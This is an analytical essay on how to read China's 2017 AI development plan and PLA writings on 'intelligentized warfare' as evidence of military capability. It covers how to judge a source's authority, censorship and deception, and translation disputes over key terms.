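# Reading Chinese AI strategy documents and intelligentized warfare writings as evidence of capability

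## What the documents are and what would count as capability

Much of what Western governments and researchers believe about artificial intelligence (AI) in the Chinese armed forces rests on published Chinese documents. Chinese officials and officers write a great deal about how the country should develop AI and how AI will change war, and foreign analysts have used these writings to judge the country's progress. Two sources matter most. The first is the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, or AIDP), a policy document issued in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet. The second is a large, untidy literature in which members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, discuss "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), the form of war they expect AI and autonomous systems to bring about.

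The cabinet issued the AIDP to civilian administrators, while officers wrote their essays on future war largely for other officers. The AIDP and the essays are not a plan and its progress reports, and neither the cabinet nor the officers set out to tell foreign readers what the PLA can do today.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council completed the AIDP on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The covering notice, document no. 35 of 2017, is addressed to the governments of the provinces, autonomous regions and centrally administered municipalities, and to the State Council's ministries, commissions and directly subordinate agencies. The list does not include the PLA, which answers to the Central Military Commission and not to the State Council. The State Council also marked the notice for public release, so the drafters knew that investors and foreign governments would read it too.

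The plan runs to well over ten thousand words in English. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, follows the original's six parts. The first describes the international situation and China's position in it, with some frank admissions of weakness. The second sets out principles and goals with target dates. The third, by far the longest, lists six groups of tasks: a research system, a "smart economy", an "intelligent society", cooperation between civilian and military bodies, infrastructure, and large state science projects. The fourth covers resources, and the fifth covers laws, standards and training for workers. The sixth, which names no military body, gives a high-level group on science and technology reform the job of coordinating the plan and an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology the job of moving it forward day to day.

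The dated goals are the passages that foreign readers need to know best.

| By | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan | No mention |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan | One of five named fields in which AI is in wide use |
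| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications as a whole world-leading; China "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's wording | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan | Much broader and deeper use |

The yuan figures describe the size of an industry, not a budget. In the section on resources, the State Council asks for more public money and for private capital to follow it, but gives no sum. If the core industry just met each threshold, it would grow by about 21 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030. Related industries would grow by about 38 per cent a year up to 2025 and then by 15 per cent. Given an agreed way of counting, an official could check in 2025 whether the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, but "wide use" in defence has no numerical threshold.

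Defence has only one paragraph of its own among the plan's tasks, about 160 words in DigiChina's English translation, or just over one per cent of the text. The State Council asks for regular communication channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military use. It also wants civilian researchers to join major defence projects, along with common standards and shared research platforms. In the only sentence on military uses, it says AI should strongly support command and decision-making, military simulation (军事推演, which DigiChina rendered literally as "military deduction") and defence equipment. The paragraph does not specify any weapon type, military unit, sum of money or date.

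Other parts mention defence only briefly. The guiding principles list it with the economy and society as an area where AI should be deeply integrated. The sections on research platforms and infrastructure say both should also serve military needs.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the analysis the translators published with their text, gives two views of how much a reader should make of this one per cent. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the first part, thought foreign observers had overplayed the military side. Modernizing the armed forces was "only one goal among others", alongside the cost of health care in an ageing country, transport in big cities and the conduct of civil servants. He compared the document to a child's Christmas list because it contained many wishes and little on how to fulfil them, but he also warned that it had real political capital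 and money behind it. Elsa Kania, in the third part, took the defence passage more seriously. She expected the PLA to draw on civilian advances for intelligentized warfare, but granted that moving a breakthrough from one domain to the other might not be straightforward.

The two views are compatible. A word count is a poor measure of military value, because several of the plan's civilian research topics, such as swarm intelligence and autonomous unmanned systems, would be as useful to an army as to a logistics company. But the AIDP contains little about a military AI programme beyond a request that civilians and the defence sector cooperate.

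Civilian ministries then wrote their own plans based on this one, which fits that reading. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's three-year programme sets some concrete metrics for 2020 and does not mention military applications (English version in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). The Ministry of Education wrote a programme for universities to implement document no. 35, as its opening lines state (*Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

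### The military writings

PLA theorists sort modern war into stages according to what wins it. The scheme appears in the 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a book by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Iida, summarizes it for English readers. In this account, the ingredients of war are materials, energy and information. Mechanized war (机械化战争) relies on materials and energy, and the side that destroys more people and equipment wins. In informatized war (信息化战争), information becomes critical. Networks allow the army, navy and air force to fight as a single force, and a cyberattack can paralyse an enemy's chain of command without physical destruction.

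Intelligentized war should be the next stage. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined it in 2018 as war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, of the same university, gave a fuller definition, in which intelligent weapons linked through an "internet of things" fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The PLA has published no precise definition of its own, and translators disagree on how to translate the term into English.

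Both of these accounts present the change as a kind of historical law. Li Minghai pairs each way of producing goods with a way of fighting: handcraft with spears and swords, machine industry with tanks and aircraft, the information industry with informatized war, and AI with intelligentized war. An author who reasons this way can confidently predict intelligentized war without having seen any equipment that would make it possible. This confident tone is common in the genre, so readers should discount it.

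Some writers see intelligentization as a continuation of informatization rather than a break from it. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, described it as the inheritance and further development of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, took a middle position, arguing that the new stage grows out of the old one because AI is a branch of information technology, but that AI might bring a revolution comparable to that of nuclear weapons, depending on how the technology develops. Iida regards something close to this middle position as the broadest common ground in the debate.

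This dispute changes what one would look for. If intelligentization continues informatization, better software in an existing command network already counts as progress towards it. If it is a break, that software is merely a late improvement to the old kind of force, and only new kinds of force would count.

The "stages" also overlap. The official goal for 2027 is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report to Congress from the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until 2025). The PLA is thus trying to supply its units with modern machines, connect those machines and add AI to them at the same time. Its later goals are to basically complete a general modernization of the force by 2035 and to have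 a "world-class" military by 2049.

PLA authors and the Chinese government discuss this in several kinds of text. Defence white papers are government statements for readers at home and abroad. The government described war as moving towards informatization in the 2015 edition, and added in the 2019 edition that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". The PLA's academies produce books that set out strategy at length, such as the *Science of Military Strategy*. The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, prints short articles by serving officers and military academics, which supply much of the material in Iida's study. Other authors publish in technical journals, Party magazines or newspapers for the general public, such as the *China Youth Daily*.

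The documents that rank above this published layer are not public. The most important are the military strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission tells the PLA what threats to prepare for and what to build first. The Department of War reports on their probable content. It places operational concepts below the guidelines, and joint doctrine, which sets out how units should operate and train, below those concepts. The main operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", is to use big data and AI to find weak points in the US military's operational system and strike them with forces from every domain.

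### Capability, intent and aspiration

In April 2019 the *PLA Daily* published an article by Yuan Yun, of the Academy of Military Science, and two co-authors on how much command authority AI should have. According to Iida, they argue that humans react too slowly in tactical actions such as air defence, missile defence and network defence, so intelligent systems should have command authority there, except in politically sensitive or unusually complex cases. At the campaign level, they would transfer part of the planning and resource allocation. Decisions on when to start and stop fighting, and on weapons that cause mass casualties, would stay with people.

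The article shows that some military researchers held an opinion and that the armed forces' newspaper was willing to print it, but not whether any air-defence unit has such a system or whether anyone with the power to order one has done so. The rest of the analysis depends on distinguishing evidence of opinion from evidence that a system has been ordered or fielded.

**Capability** is what a force can do now, with equipment it has fielded and people it has trained. **Intent** is what a leadership has decided to build or do. **Aspiration** is what someone would like to see happen, whether or not anyone has decided on it or has the means. Yuan's article expresses an aspiration. It would become evidence of intent if the Central Military Commission adopted the proposal, and the capability would exist only once crews could run an air-defence battle as Yuan proposes.

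The AIDP mixes intent with aspiration. Its tasks for ministries show intent, because the State Council decided to have them carried out. Its official goal that China should lead the world in 2030 is an aspiration, because the State Council could not decide how China's scientists would compare with others thirteen years later. The plan contains almost nothing about present military capability.

Capability also means being able to do a particular thing against a particular opponent. The PLA has large numbers of missiles that can reach Taiwan. Yet the Department of War judged that in a campaign of joint strikes, the PLA would probably struggle to assess the damage fast enough to order a second attack, because this takes close coordination between services. Evidence that China has precision missiles therefore does not settle whether it can run a precision campaign.

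### The chain from an idea to proficiency

In *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker drew on American experience in the Cold War and found that military innovation typically passes through speculation, experimentation and implementation. It can fail at any stage. Finer stages are more useful for judging a particular Chinese system: a published idea, research, a prototype, purchase, fielding, training and, finally, proficiency in war.

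Suppose the system is a program that recommends targets to a theatre commander. An officer proposes it in an article, which takes almost no effort. Researchers then show that the method works on data they have chosen, and a laboratory builds a version that runs in a demonstration with its makers standing by. So far nobody has had to give anything up for it. A purchase is stronger evidence because the armed forces must spend money they could have spent on something else, though a contract for two test sets means less than one for two hundred.

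Fielding means that headquarters have the program on their own networks, fed by their own sensors, with people who can repair it. Training means that staff officers have used it in exercises often enough to know when to distrust it, and that they know from doctrine who may overrule it. Proficiency in war is harder still, because the staff must make good decisions in time while an enemy jams the sensors, feeds them false signals and destroys some of the computers.

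The later links do not necessarily follow quickly. PLA officers debated informatized war vigorously through the 2010s, but according to the Department of War, the generation of doctrine then in force dated from 1999, and the PLA did not issue the capstone text of the next one until November 2020. PLA leaders named the delay as a key obstacle to joint operations. The force began studying and exercising the new doctrine as a whole only after 2020. The National Defense University rebuilt its course for joint commanders in 2021, and officers in at least one revised course must now work through three scenarios as a theatre commander.

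Multi-domain precision warfare also shows a gap between published ideas and capability. PLA authors began writing about the concept in 2021, and fast processing of battlefield information is central to it. In a 2024 report on the PLA, the Department expressed doubts about damage assessment, a closely related skill. So a reader in 2024 could have found a developed concept in print while the PLA, if the Department is right, still had trouble with ordinary processing of battlefield information.

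The order of the links is not fixed either. Armed forces can buy a commercial product and work out the theory afterwards. The PLA has also tried to quickly apply what it observed of autonomous platforms in the Russia-Ukraine war to its force structure and training, a shorter route than decades of debate about the nature of war. A secret programme may reach fielding without appearing in print, so the absence of a capability from published texts is weak evidence that it does not exist.

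### Why analysts read texts at all

Given all this, direct observation would be preferable. Analysts turn to texts because they can observe so little of the chain directly.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. China withholds the strategic guidelines and has not revealed significant requirements of its 2027 goals, and the Department of War accuses it of obfuscating information about them. The Central Military Commission set the goals internally at the end of 2019, but the public first heard of them in October 2020.

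Budgets are less useful as evidence than they would be elsewhere. The Department reports that China's *announced* defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as Party leader, but that total does not show how much went to AI, or whether the AI money went to laboratories or brigades.

War would be the real test, but the PLA has not fought a major one since 1979, against Vietnam. Exercises are a partial substitute. Foreign militaries watched two large ones around Taiwan in 2024 and could count ships and aircraft, but neither exercise involved an enemy that fired back, and software is much harder to count than ships. The Department judges that Chinese leaders probably see the PLA's capabilities for a Taiwan campaign as improving but remain unsure that it could take the island while holding off the United States. Those leaders have full access to the force, so a foreign reader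 relying on a newspaper article cannot expect certainty either.

Any article on intelligentized war shows that the idea exists. It may also support conclusions about later links in the chain, such as research under way, money committed, equipment in units or crews able to use it, depending on who wrote it and with what authority, what the Chinese terms mean, and whether a sentence describes something that has happened or something its author wants.

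## Finding out who wrote a text and how much authority it has

*So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (Mattis, 2015) suggests that newcomers can quickly judge whether a writer on the Chinese military is worth reading by checking which of two Chinese books the writer relies on. Two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* as individuals thinking about the future of war. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science, which reports to the Central Military Commission, wrote *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated the text with the relevant PLA departments. Mattis thinks an analyst who favors *Unrestricted Warfare*, or never mentions *The Science of Military Strategy*, can offer little insight into how the PLA has decided to wage war.

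The colonels may have been the more original thinkers and may turn out to be right, but nobody else in the PLA had to agree with them. When 35 researchers coordinate a draft, the departments concerned can strike out what they reject, so the final text is closer to an agreed view.

The test only covers two books, though. For a more general method, *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis, 2015) cites criteria from the CNA Corporation, an American research organization formerly called the Center for Naval Analyses. By these criteria, an authoritative book most likely has principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and its compilers will have coordinated it across the relevant departments.

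### Five things to establish

The same approach works for shorter texts. A reader needs to find out which body issued the text, what post the author holds, who published it, whom it was written for, and whether it records a decision or argues for one.

Readers can easily confuse a text's publisher with the body that issued it. The *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, but the Commission does not issue the essays that the newspaper's editors print. A military imprint is also weak evidence of a text's authority. The Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology all have presses, and Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers most of their textbooks helpful but less authoritative than *The Science of Military Strategy*.

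The *PLA Daily* doesn't always print its authors' positions. A line at the foot of a book review by Xiong Xinglin (2026) in September placed him in the Academy of Military Science's institute for political work. Two months later, the paper ran an essay on AI and strategic management by Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin (2026) without giving a rank or unit for either man. When the paper omits these details, someone has to look them up. In *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, the translator of an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng traced them to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. That university trains the PLA's most senior commanders, so the pair's ideas may reach people who will one day run a campaign, but the article presents their own views rather than the university's.

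Xiong's review shows why a text's intended readers need to be checked separately from the body that produced it. The propaganda bureau of the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department organized the book he reviewed, the 2026 volume in a series on "hot" theoretical topics that has appeared every year since 2008. Few publications have a more senior body behind them. But the book is popular reading for troops, with chapters on why the Long March succeeded and why so many corruption cases keep coming to light, and is not a useful source of ideas about command software.

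The last check, whether a text states a decision or argues for one, is the hardest because Chinese authors use the same verbs for both, and a reader who sees only the translated sentence cannot tell which it is. Xia and Gao are asking for a change when they write that the PLA "must" (必须) reshape the way it thinks about management. Xi Jinping used the same word on 1 July 2026, when he said that the armed forces must reach their 2027 goal on schedule, but his "must" is an instruction because he chairs the Central Military Commission.

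### The ranks, from the top down

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the research organization RAND, shows who is responsible for each level of the official hierarchy. Party leaders are responsible for the guiding theory, the Central Military Commission for the strategic guidelines, and the Commission together with the Academy of Military Science for operational concepts and doctrine. A published text's authority depends on how close its authors are to these bodies.

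**Leadership speeches and Commission guidance** carry the most authority. Fei Shiting and colleagues (2026) quoted Xi's July speech at the Party's 105th anniversary in a joint report for the *PLA Daily*, the *People's Daily* and the Xinhua news agency. No officer could openly contradict the speech, but the passage they quoted on the armed forces mentions no weapon, unit or technology. The Commission's trial guidelines on joint operations, issued on 13 November 2020, would be far more informative, but the PLA has never released the full text.

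A third text near this level is the PLA's official dictionary of military terms (军语). In late November 2026 the *PLA Daily* (2026) reported that the PLA had begun issuing a new edition to the whole force. It replaces the 2011 edition, and the compilers updated more than 80 per cent of the content. One of the new entries is "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" (无人集群饱和攻击). The entry is good evidence that the PLA has agreed on a name for such an attack and wants every service to use it, but not that any unit could carry one out.

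**Defence white papers** are government statements and come next. Mattis called them propaganda but recommended them because "useful propaganda must contain truth". He used them for terms, concepts and policies, but warned against relying on them to establish which units exist or what they can do. He suggested checking earlier editions when a recent one is vague, since they sometimes explain a point better. The newest is from 2019.

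**Textbooks** rank lower than white papers, but they are often better evidence of how the PLA would like to fight, because officers have to learn from them. *The Science of Military Strategy* is the standard text on strategy. For operations such as a blockade or an island landing, Morris knows of only one authoritative textbook, *The Science of Campaigns*. The National Defense University published it in 2006, ten years before the PLA reorganized into joint theatre commands.

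**Journals** come next. Morris considers *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, both from the Academy of Military Science, arguably the most authoritative. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. According to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian-language account of that report for the news site Internetua, Zhu wrote that the PLA should use algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

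Then come the **theory pages of the *PLA Daily***, where Xia and Gao published, and last **books by individual officers**, such as *Unrestricted Warfare*.

An author's post can give a text more or less authority than its venue suggests. Zhu's rank as a serving general adds considerable authority, but he runs a university, not a fighting command. In *No Easy Task* (2015), written for *The National Interest*, Mattis complained that English-language reports cited retired and academic officers far more than senior commanders and the people who develop new ways of operating. Professors are probably cited more because commanders rarely publish.

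Among the texts foreigners can read, those with the most authority tend to have the least detail, and the detailed ones come from people who cannot commit the PLA to anything. An analyst who wants to know about AI in air defence will find paragraphs on it in a newspaper essay and perhaps half a sentence in a speech. The analyst may then be tempted to treat the essay's details as if they had the speech's authority.

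### Two editions of one book

A title alone does not always identify which institution produced a text. The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University have between them produced six editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* in about four decades. The two that matter most now are the Academy's 2013 edition and the University's 2020 edition.

Morris ranks the older book higher because its strategic thought is more detailed and because of who wrote it. The RAND hierarchy helps explain the second reason, since the Academy takes part in producing doctrine. Morris grants that the 2020 edition has new sections on China's security environment and new technologies, but finds that it mostly recycles earlier thinking.

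He acknowledges that his ranking has a drawback. The 2013 book predates the 2016 reorganization and most of what the PLA has written about AI, so the lower-ranking edition is more useful on intelligentized warfare.

*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) overstates the authority of the 2020 edition, which is a university textbook. The paper treats it as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that codifies AI in Chinese strategy, and ends by calling it a blueprint for China's military future. But the Central Military Commission issues doctrine, and a university textbook cannot codify anything on its behalf. The Commission had its own document on joint operations in 2020, which nobody outside has read in full. The textbook does support the more modest but useful claim that from 2020 the PLA's senior university was teaching that AI would be central to future war. Officers who learned this may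 act on it later.

### Officers who disagree in print

Mattis argued that the PLA cannot require its officers to express a single view, though foreign readers often expect this of a disciplined Party army. An armed force that wants to conduct fast, closely coordinated operations needs its officers to discuss equipment and tactics, and in his view they can only do so in open publications. Apart from factual news reports, most of what they write on tactics and procedures is therefore opinion and not a statement of what the PLA intends.

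For example, in the issue of *China Military Science* that Bloomberg described, Zhu wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. In the same issue, a group from his own university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms that help commanders digest information and draw up plans. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, but someone who read only Zhu would expect a more automated PLA than someone who read only the group's proposal.

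Repetition helps to distinguish a settled position from one writer's opinion. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) attributes to the military a position that the *PLA Daily* has printed for years. That inference is reasonable because it rests on years of articles rather than a single essay. Even so, the repetition may reflect only the newspaper's editorial policy.

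### Censorship, propaganda and deception

The Party supervises all of this debate, and Party writers say so openly. In November 2026 the *PLA Daily* printed a long article under the name of a research centre for Xi Jinping's military thought (2026); the online version also lists three individual authors. The article states that "politicians" must run the newspapers, journals, broadcasters and news websites, and that the authorities must hold people to account for deviating from the correct line. The phrase about "politicians" running the press is a standard Party formula for political control of it.

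Secrecy rules also keep out of public writing most of what a reader would want to know to judge capability. On 8 February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released measures on military information online, which ban the spread of military secrets and undisclosed information about defence technology. Morris, citing CNN, reports that they cover weapons development and testing, drills, deployments, and the organization, tasks and combat capabilities of units, unless the PLA has itself disclosed them. If an essay on AI mentions no equipment, the equipment may be lacking or the author may have obeyed the rules, and a reader cannot tell which from the essay alone.

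Deliberate deception is harder to assess. Mattis warned that many of the officers who appear in public debate belong to the political warfare and external propaganda community and are not specialists in fighting. They write to shape how people see the PLA or to strengthen deterrence, though some just have strong views. In *No Easy Task* he described a Chinese publishing landscape "filled with deliberately distortive voices". AI is an especially good subject for an author who wants to frighten an opponent, because outsiders cannot count algorithms.

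There are mostly practical reasons not to expect much deception in professional texts. A false textbook meant to fool foreign analysts would also mislead the thousands of Chinese officers who study it, unless the PLA taught them the real version somewhere else. It would also undermine the discussion that Mattis thinks a modernizing force needs. Leaving things out or being optimistic is much easier than making things up.

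Wholesale invention seems unlikely in a textbook or specialist journal and more plausible in television commentary or an article meant for foreigners. The *PLA Daily* is somewhere in between, because both officers and the public read it. Boasting makes the PLA look stronger than it is, while secrecy hides what it has, so a reader can't apply one standard correction to every text.

Some errors in Chinese sources are ordinary mistakes, made with no intent to deceive. In 2013, for example, Mattis noted, Chinese newspapers used "regiment" and "brigade" interchangeably for helicopter units, although the PLA had expanded only some of the regiments into brigades.

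### A shrinking supply

Grading works best with several texts to compare, and Morris's main complaint is that fewer and fewer are available. The PLA removed access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago. Analysts have long expected an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* that covers the 2016 reforms, but PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to him that neither institution is preparing one. The *PLA Daily* (2026) did run a November headline urging faster work on a "system" of Chinese military theory books, but new books won't help outsiders much if the PLA keeps them internal. The new dictionary may be one such book, since the newspaper mentioned distribution to the forces but not a public sale.

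Morris also wrote in July 2026 that *China Military Science* appears to be no longer available to the public. Only weeks later, Bloomberg described the latest issue, as Internetua (2026) also reported. These accounts can both be right, because the Academy evidently still produces the journal and Morris's point concerns who can get it. Bloomberg called the articles a rare look at how China is modernizing its forces, which suggests that not just anyone can order the journal, but its reporters did not explain how they obtained the issue. For now, the safest description is that the journal is still published but hard to get, which also makes it hard for a second analyst to check what the first one quotes.

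Morris wants the United States government to make its translations public again. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, under the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches for decades, and universities could subscribe. The service became the Open Source Center in 2005 and shifted its focus towards classified customers. The CIA ended the last public feed in 2013. Morris proposes that Congress move the work to the Library of Congress, which would give access to vetted universities, non-profit organizations and think tanks.

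He answers several objections. Commercial databases exist, but they are expensive, and their owners have little reason to collect obscure PLA journals. Excerpts and summaries would avoid most of the copyright problems. To the objection that AI can now translate Chinese cheaply, he replies that people are still needed to judge the standing of authors and institutions and to tell doctrine from speculation. This last reply is the strongest part of his case, because cheap translation gives many more people access to Chinese military essays, but a fluent translation doesn't show them whether a text is a captain's opinion or an order.

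The evidence that missing texts cause bad judgements is weaker. Morris describes war games in which colleagues playing China proposed early attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians, or even pre-emptive nuclear strikes. He considers these moves contrary to both China's record and its doctrinal books, and blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country reasons as one's own would. But those books already existed, so the mistake suggests that his colleagues had not read them. That is an argument for translation and training more than for new material. Morris also accepts that no translation service can supply what the PLA does not release.

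### One article, line by line

Xia and Gao's essay *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效* (Raising the Quality and Efficiency of Strategic Management under Intelligentized Conditions) appeared on 26 November 2026 in a column of special articles on military affairs, war and fighting. "Strategic management" here means planning the development of the armed forces and allocating their resources. The essay names two authors without giving an affiliation, and it does not refer to any order or regulation that it explains. Judging by these external details, it is an opinion that the editors found acceptable.

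The sentences themselves are of several kinds.

| What Xia and Gao write, condensed | How they put it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| AI has entered deeply into military affairs and changed the form of war | As fact | A view of war in general; no force or system named |
| A layered, vertical organization may suffer from poor information flow and weak coordination | As a possibility | The authors' dissatisfaction with such organizations |
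| Intelligent technology has removed barriers of information, time and space in strategic management | As completed | Very little, for want of a place, a date or a user |
| AI algorithms can filter and model huge amounts of strategic data | As an ability | A belief about the technology, not about a Chinese product |
| Build a specialized platform for simulating military strategy with AI | As a task | A proposal |
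| Keep optimizing the various intelligent platforms for strategic management | As a task | A proposal, and a hint that some platforms exist |
| Train people who know both military strategy and AI | As a task | A proposal, consistent with a shortage of such people |

The sentence in the third row is the most likely to mislead. Its Chinese verb carries the particle 了, which here marks the action as complete, so "has removed" is a fair translation. Quoted alone, the sentence would look like a report that the PLA already plans its development with AI. Further down, however, the authors ask for someone to build the platform that such planning would need.

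The phrase "keep optimizing" (持续优化) in the sixth row implies that there is already something to optimize. It is a cliché of Chinese official prose, so it doesn't prove that anything exists, but it gives an analyst something to look for in procurement notices or research papers. Nothing else in the essay, which is several thousand characters long, comes as close to describing equipment the PLA has.

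An essay's examples can also mislead, because a hasty summary could easily credit the PLA with systems that the essay places in the future or in foreign forces. In the same month, the *PLA Daily* printed an article by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei (2026) on how forces might improve their software during a war. They describe aircraft that update their electronic-warfare programs in flight, and a virtual combat system that has greatly shortened the time needed to update ships' software. The aircraft belong to "future war". They present the virtual system as already existing, but attribute it to "the militaries of strong countries" (强国军队), a phrase PLA writers use for leading foreign forces.

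### From newspaper article to "internal report"

Texts also come to seem more authoritative as other people pass them on. In September 2025 the *PLA Daily* published "How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" by Chai Shan, a military author who had written on air power before. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, translated it and said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The following February, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's heavy emphasis on advanced air war with stealth, drones and high-technology weapons.

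The think tank's phrase is defensible, since the editors of the Central Military Commission's newspaper would be very unlikely to print an unorthodox forecast. *The Washington Times* made three errors. It called an article a report, described a publicly available text as internal, which made it sound like a leak, and presented one author's prediction that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized as a description of what the PLA is doing. It did name the Chinese newspaper in its second paragraph, under a different English title, *Liberation Army News*, so a careful reader could correct these errors. Chai's article shows only that in September 2025 the PLA's official newspaper printed a military author's forecast that AI will come to dominate air war.

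## Translating the terms on which the reading depends

A few terms in the strategy texts have competing English translations that lead to different conclusions about what China wants or already has. Someone who reads only one translation will not know that the translator had a choice. Some other differences don't affect the conclusions, such as whether a writer calls 解放军报 the *PLA Daily* or, as *The Washington Times* did, *Liberation Army News*.

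### One adjective in the goal for 2030

The State Council wants China to 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. The words for "become", "world", "artificial intelligence" and "innovation center" are easy to translate, but 主要 is difficult because it can mean either "major" or "primary".

DigiChina's translation reads "the world's primary AI innovation center". Elsa Kania, one of its translators, preferred "premier" in her own article, which 中国经贸聚焦 reprinted as *China’s Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017). *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, also uses "premier". Publications in China tend to use milder wording. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) says China expected to become "a major center" for AI innovation. *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), from the state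 news agency Xinhua, has first "a major global AI innovation center" and then, within three paragraphs, "the world's major AI innovation center".

Chinese has no equivalent of "a" or "the". The word 主要 can mean "main", for the one thing that matters most, as in 主要原因 (the main reason), or "major", for any member of a leading group, as in 主要国家 (the major countries).

In the plan's opening section, the State Council uses 世界主要 in the group sense. It refers to 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries", and there are several of those. "A major center" is therefore a possible reading of the goal. The stronger reading is also possible, because "countries" has to be plural in that phrase, while "center" does not have to be plural in the goal. The sentence containing the goal gives the stronger reading some support, since it also calls for Chinese theory, technology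 and applications to reach a world-leading level, but several countries can be at that level at once.

No specialist in Chinese official language seems to have published an argument for one version over the other. Kania worked on a translation that used "primary" but wrote "premier" under her own name, so she may not have thought the choice mattered much. Xinhua and Caixin write in English for foreigners and may prefer a modest phrase, though Xinhua's switching between "a" and "the" looks more like carelessness than policy. This evidence doesn't show either version to be wrong.

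The choice between "a major center" and "the primary center" matters a good deal to anyone assessing the plan. If American laboratories are still ahead in 2030 and China is a clear second, China will have met the goal of becoming a major center, arguably years earlier, but missed the goal of becoming the primary one. The two versions also suggest different intentions, because a country can become a major center without displacing anyone.

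Once a translation is in circulation, other writers build on the English. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) has China "emerging as the primary center for AI innovation by 2030" and doesn't mention a milder reading. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the goal is for China to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology. The English translation does use the word "primary", but to describe a "center", and a leader is usually just one country. Caixin's article exaggerates differently, with a headline that has China becoming the world leader by 2025, whereas the State Council wanted only *some* technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by then. The article's later sentence about 2030, however, is the mildest version available.

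### Whether a new kind of war has begun

The Chinese government issues its defence white papers in both Chinese and English, so the English edition is official, unlike DigiChina's translation, but it can still differ from the Chinese. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, compared the two versions of one sentence from the 2019 white paper and added his own translation.

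| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese edition | 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变 | 智能化战争初现端倪 |
| Official English edition | "War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" | "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" |
| Dahm's translation | The form of war is "accelerating toward an informationized warfare evolution" | "there are indications" that intelligentized warfare is emerging |

Dahm's translation of the second half is closer to the Chinese. 端倪 is a first clue or inkling, and 初现 means that it has just appeared, so the Chinese drafters wrote that the first signs were already there. Something on the horizon is in sight but has yet to arrive. The difference is small, but it could mislead a reader of the English edition who is trying to date the leadership's views into concluding that in 2019 Beijing still placed this kind of war in the future.

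Dahm's version of the first half of the sentence is harder to defend. He argues that the drafters meant an evolution *within* informatized warfare, not towards it. But 向 … 演变 ordinarily means "evolve towards", as the official translators have it. They did omit 加速, which adds that the change is speeding up. Dahm's historical evidence is better. The government had already described the form of war as developing towards informatization in the 2002 white paper, and the PLA then spent years building its theory around that idea. By 2019 informatized war was hardly new to its officers. His conclusion about PLA thinking may well be right even if this sentence doesn't prove it.

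Neither version is evidence of what the PLA had, because the sentence is about war in general and the first signs could have been in American or Russian forces. The Chinese military scholars Dahm read all thought China was well behind the United States in military AI, so they at least did not think China was the place to look for those signs.

### 智能化 and its English substitutes

The official translators also wrote "intelligent warfare" where Dahm uses "intelligentized". The translator of Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* finds "intelligentized" awkward but notes that it is the standard term among Western scholars of the PLA.

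智能化 means the process of making something intelligent. 智能 is intelligence as an ability, and Chinese speakers use it where English speakers would say "smart" (a smartphone is a 智能手机). 化 works much like "-ize" or "-ization" and turns the word before it into a process.

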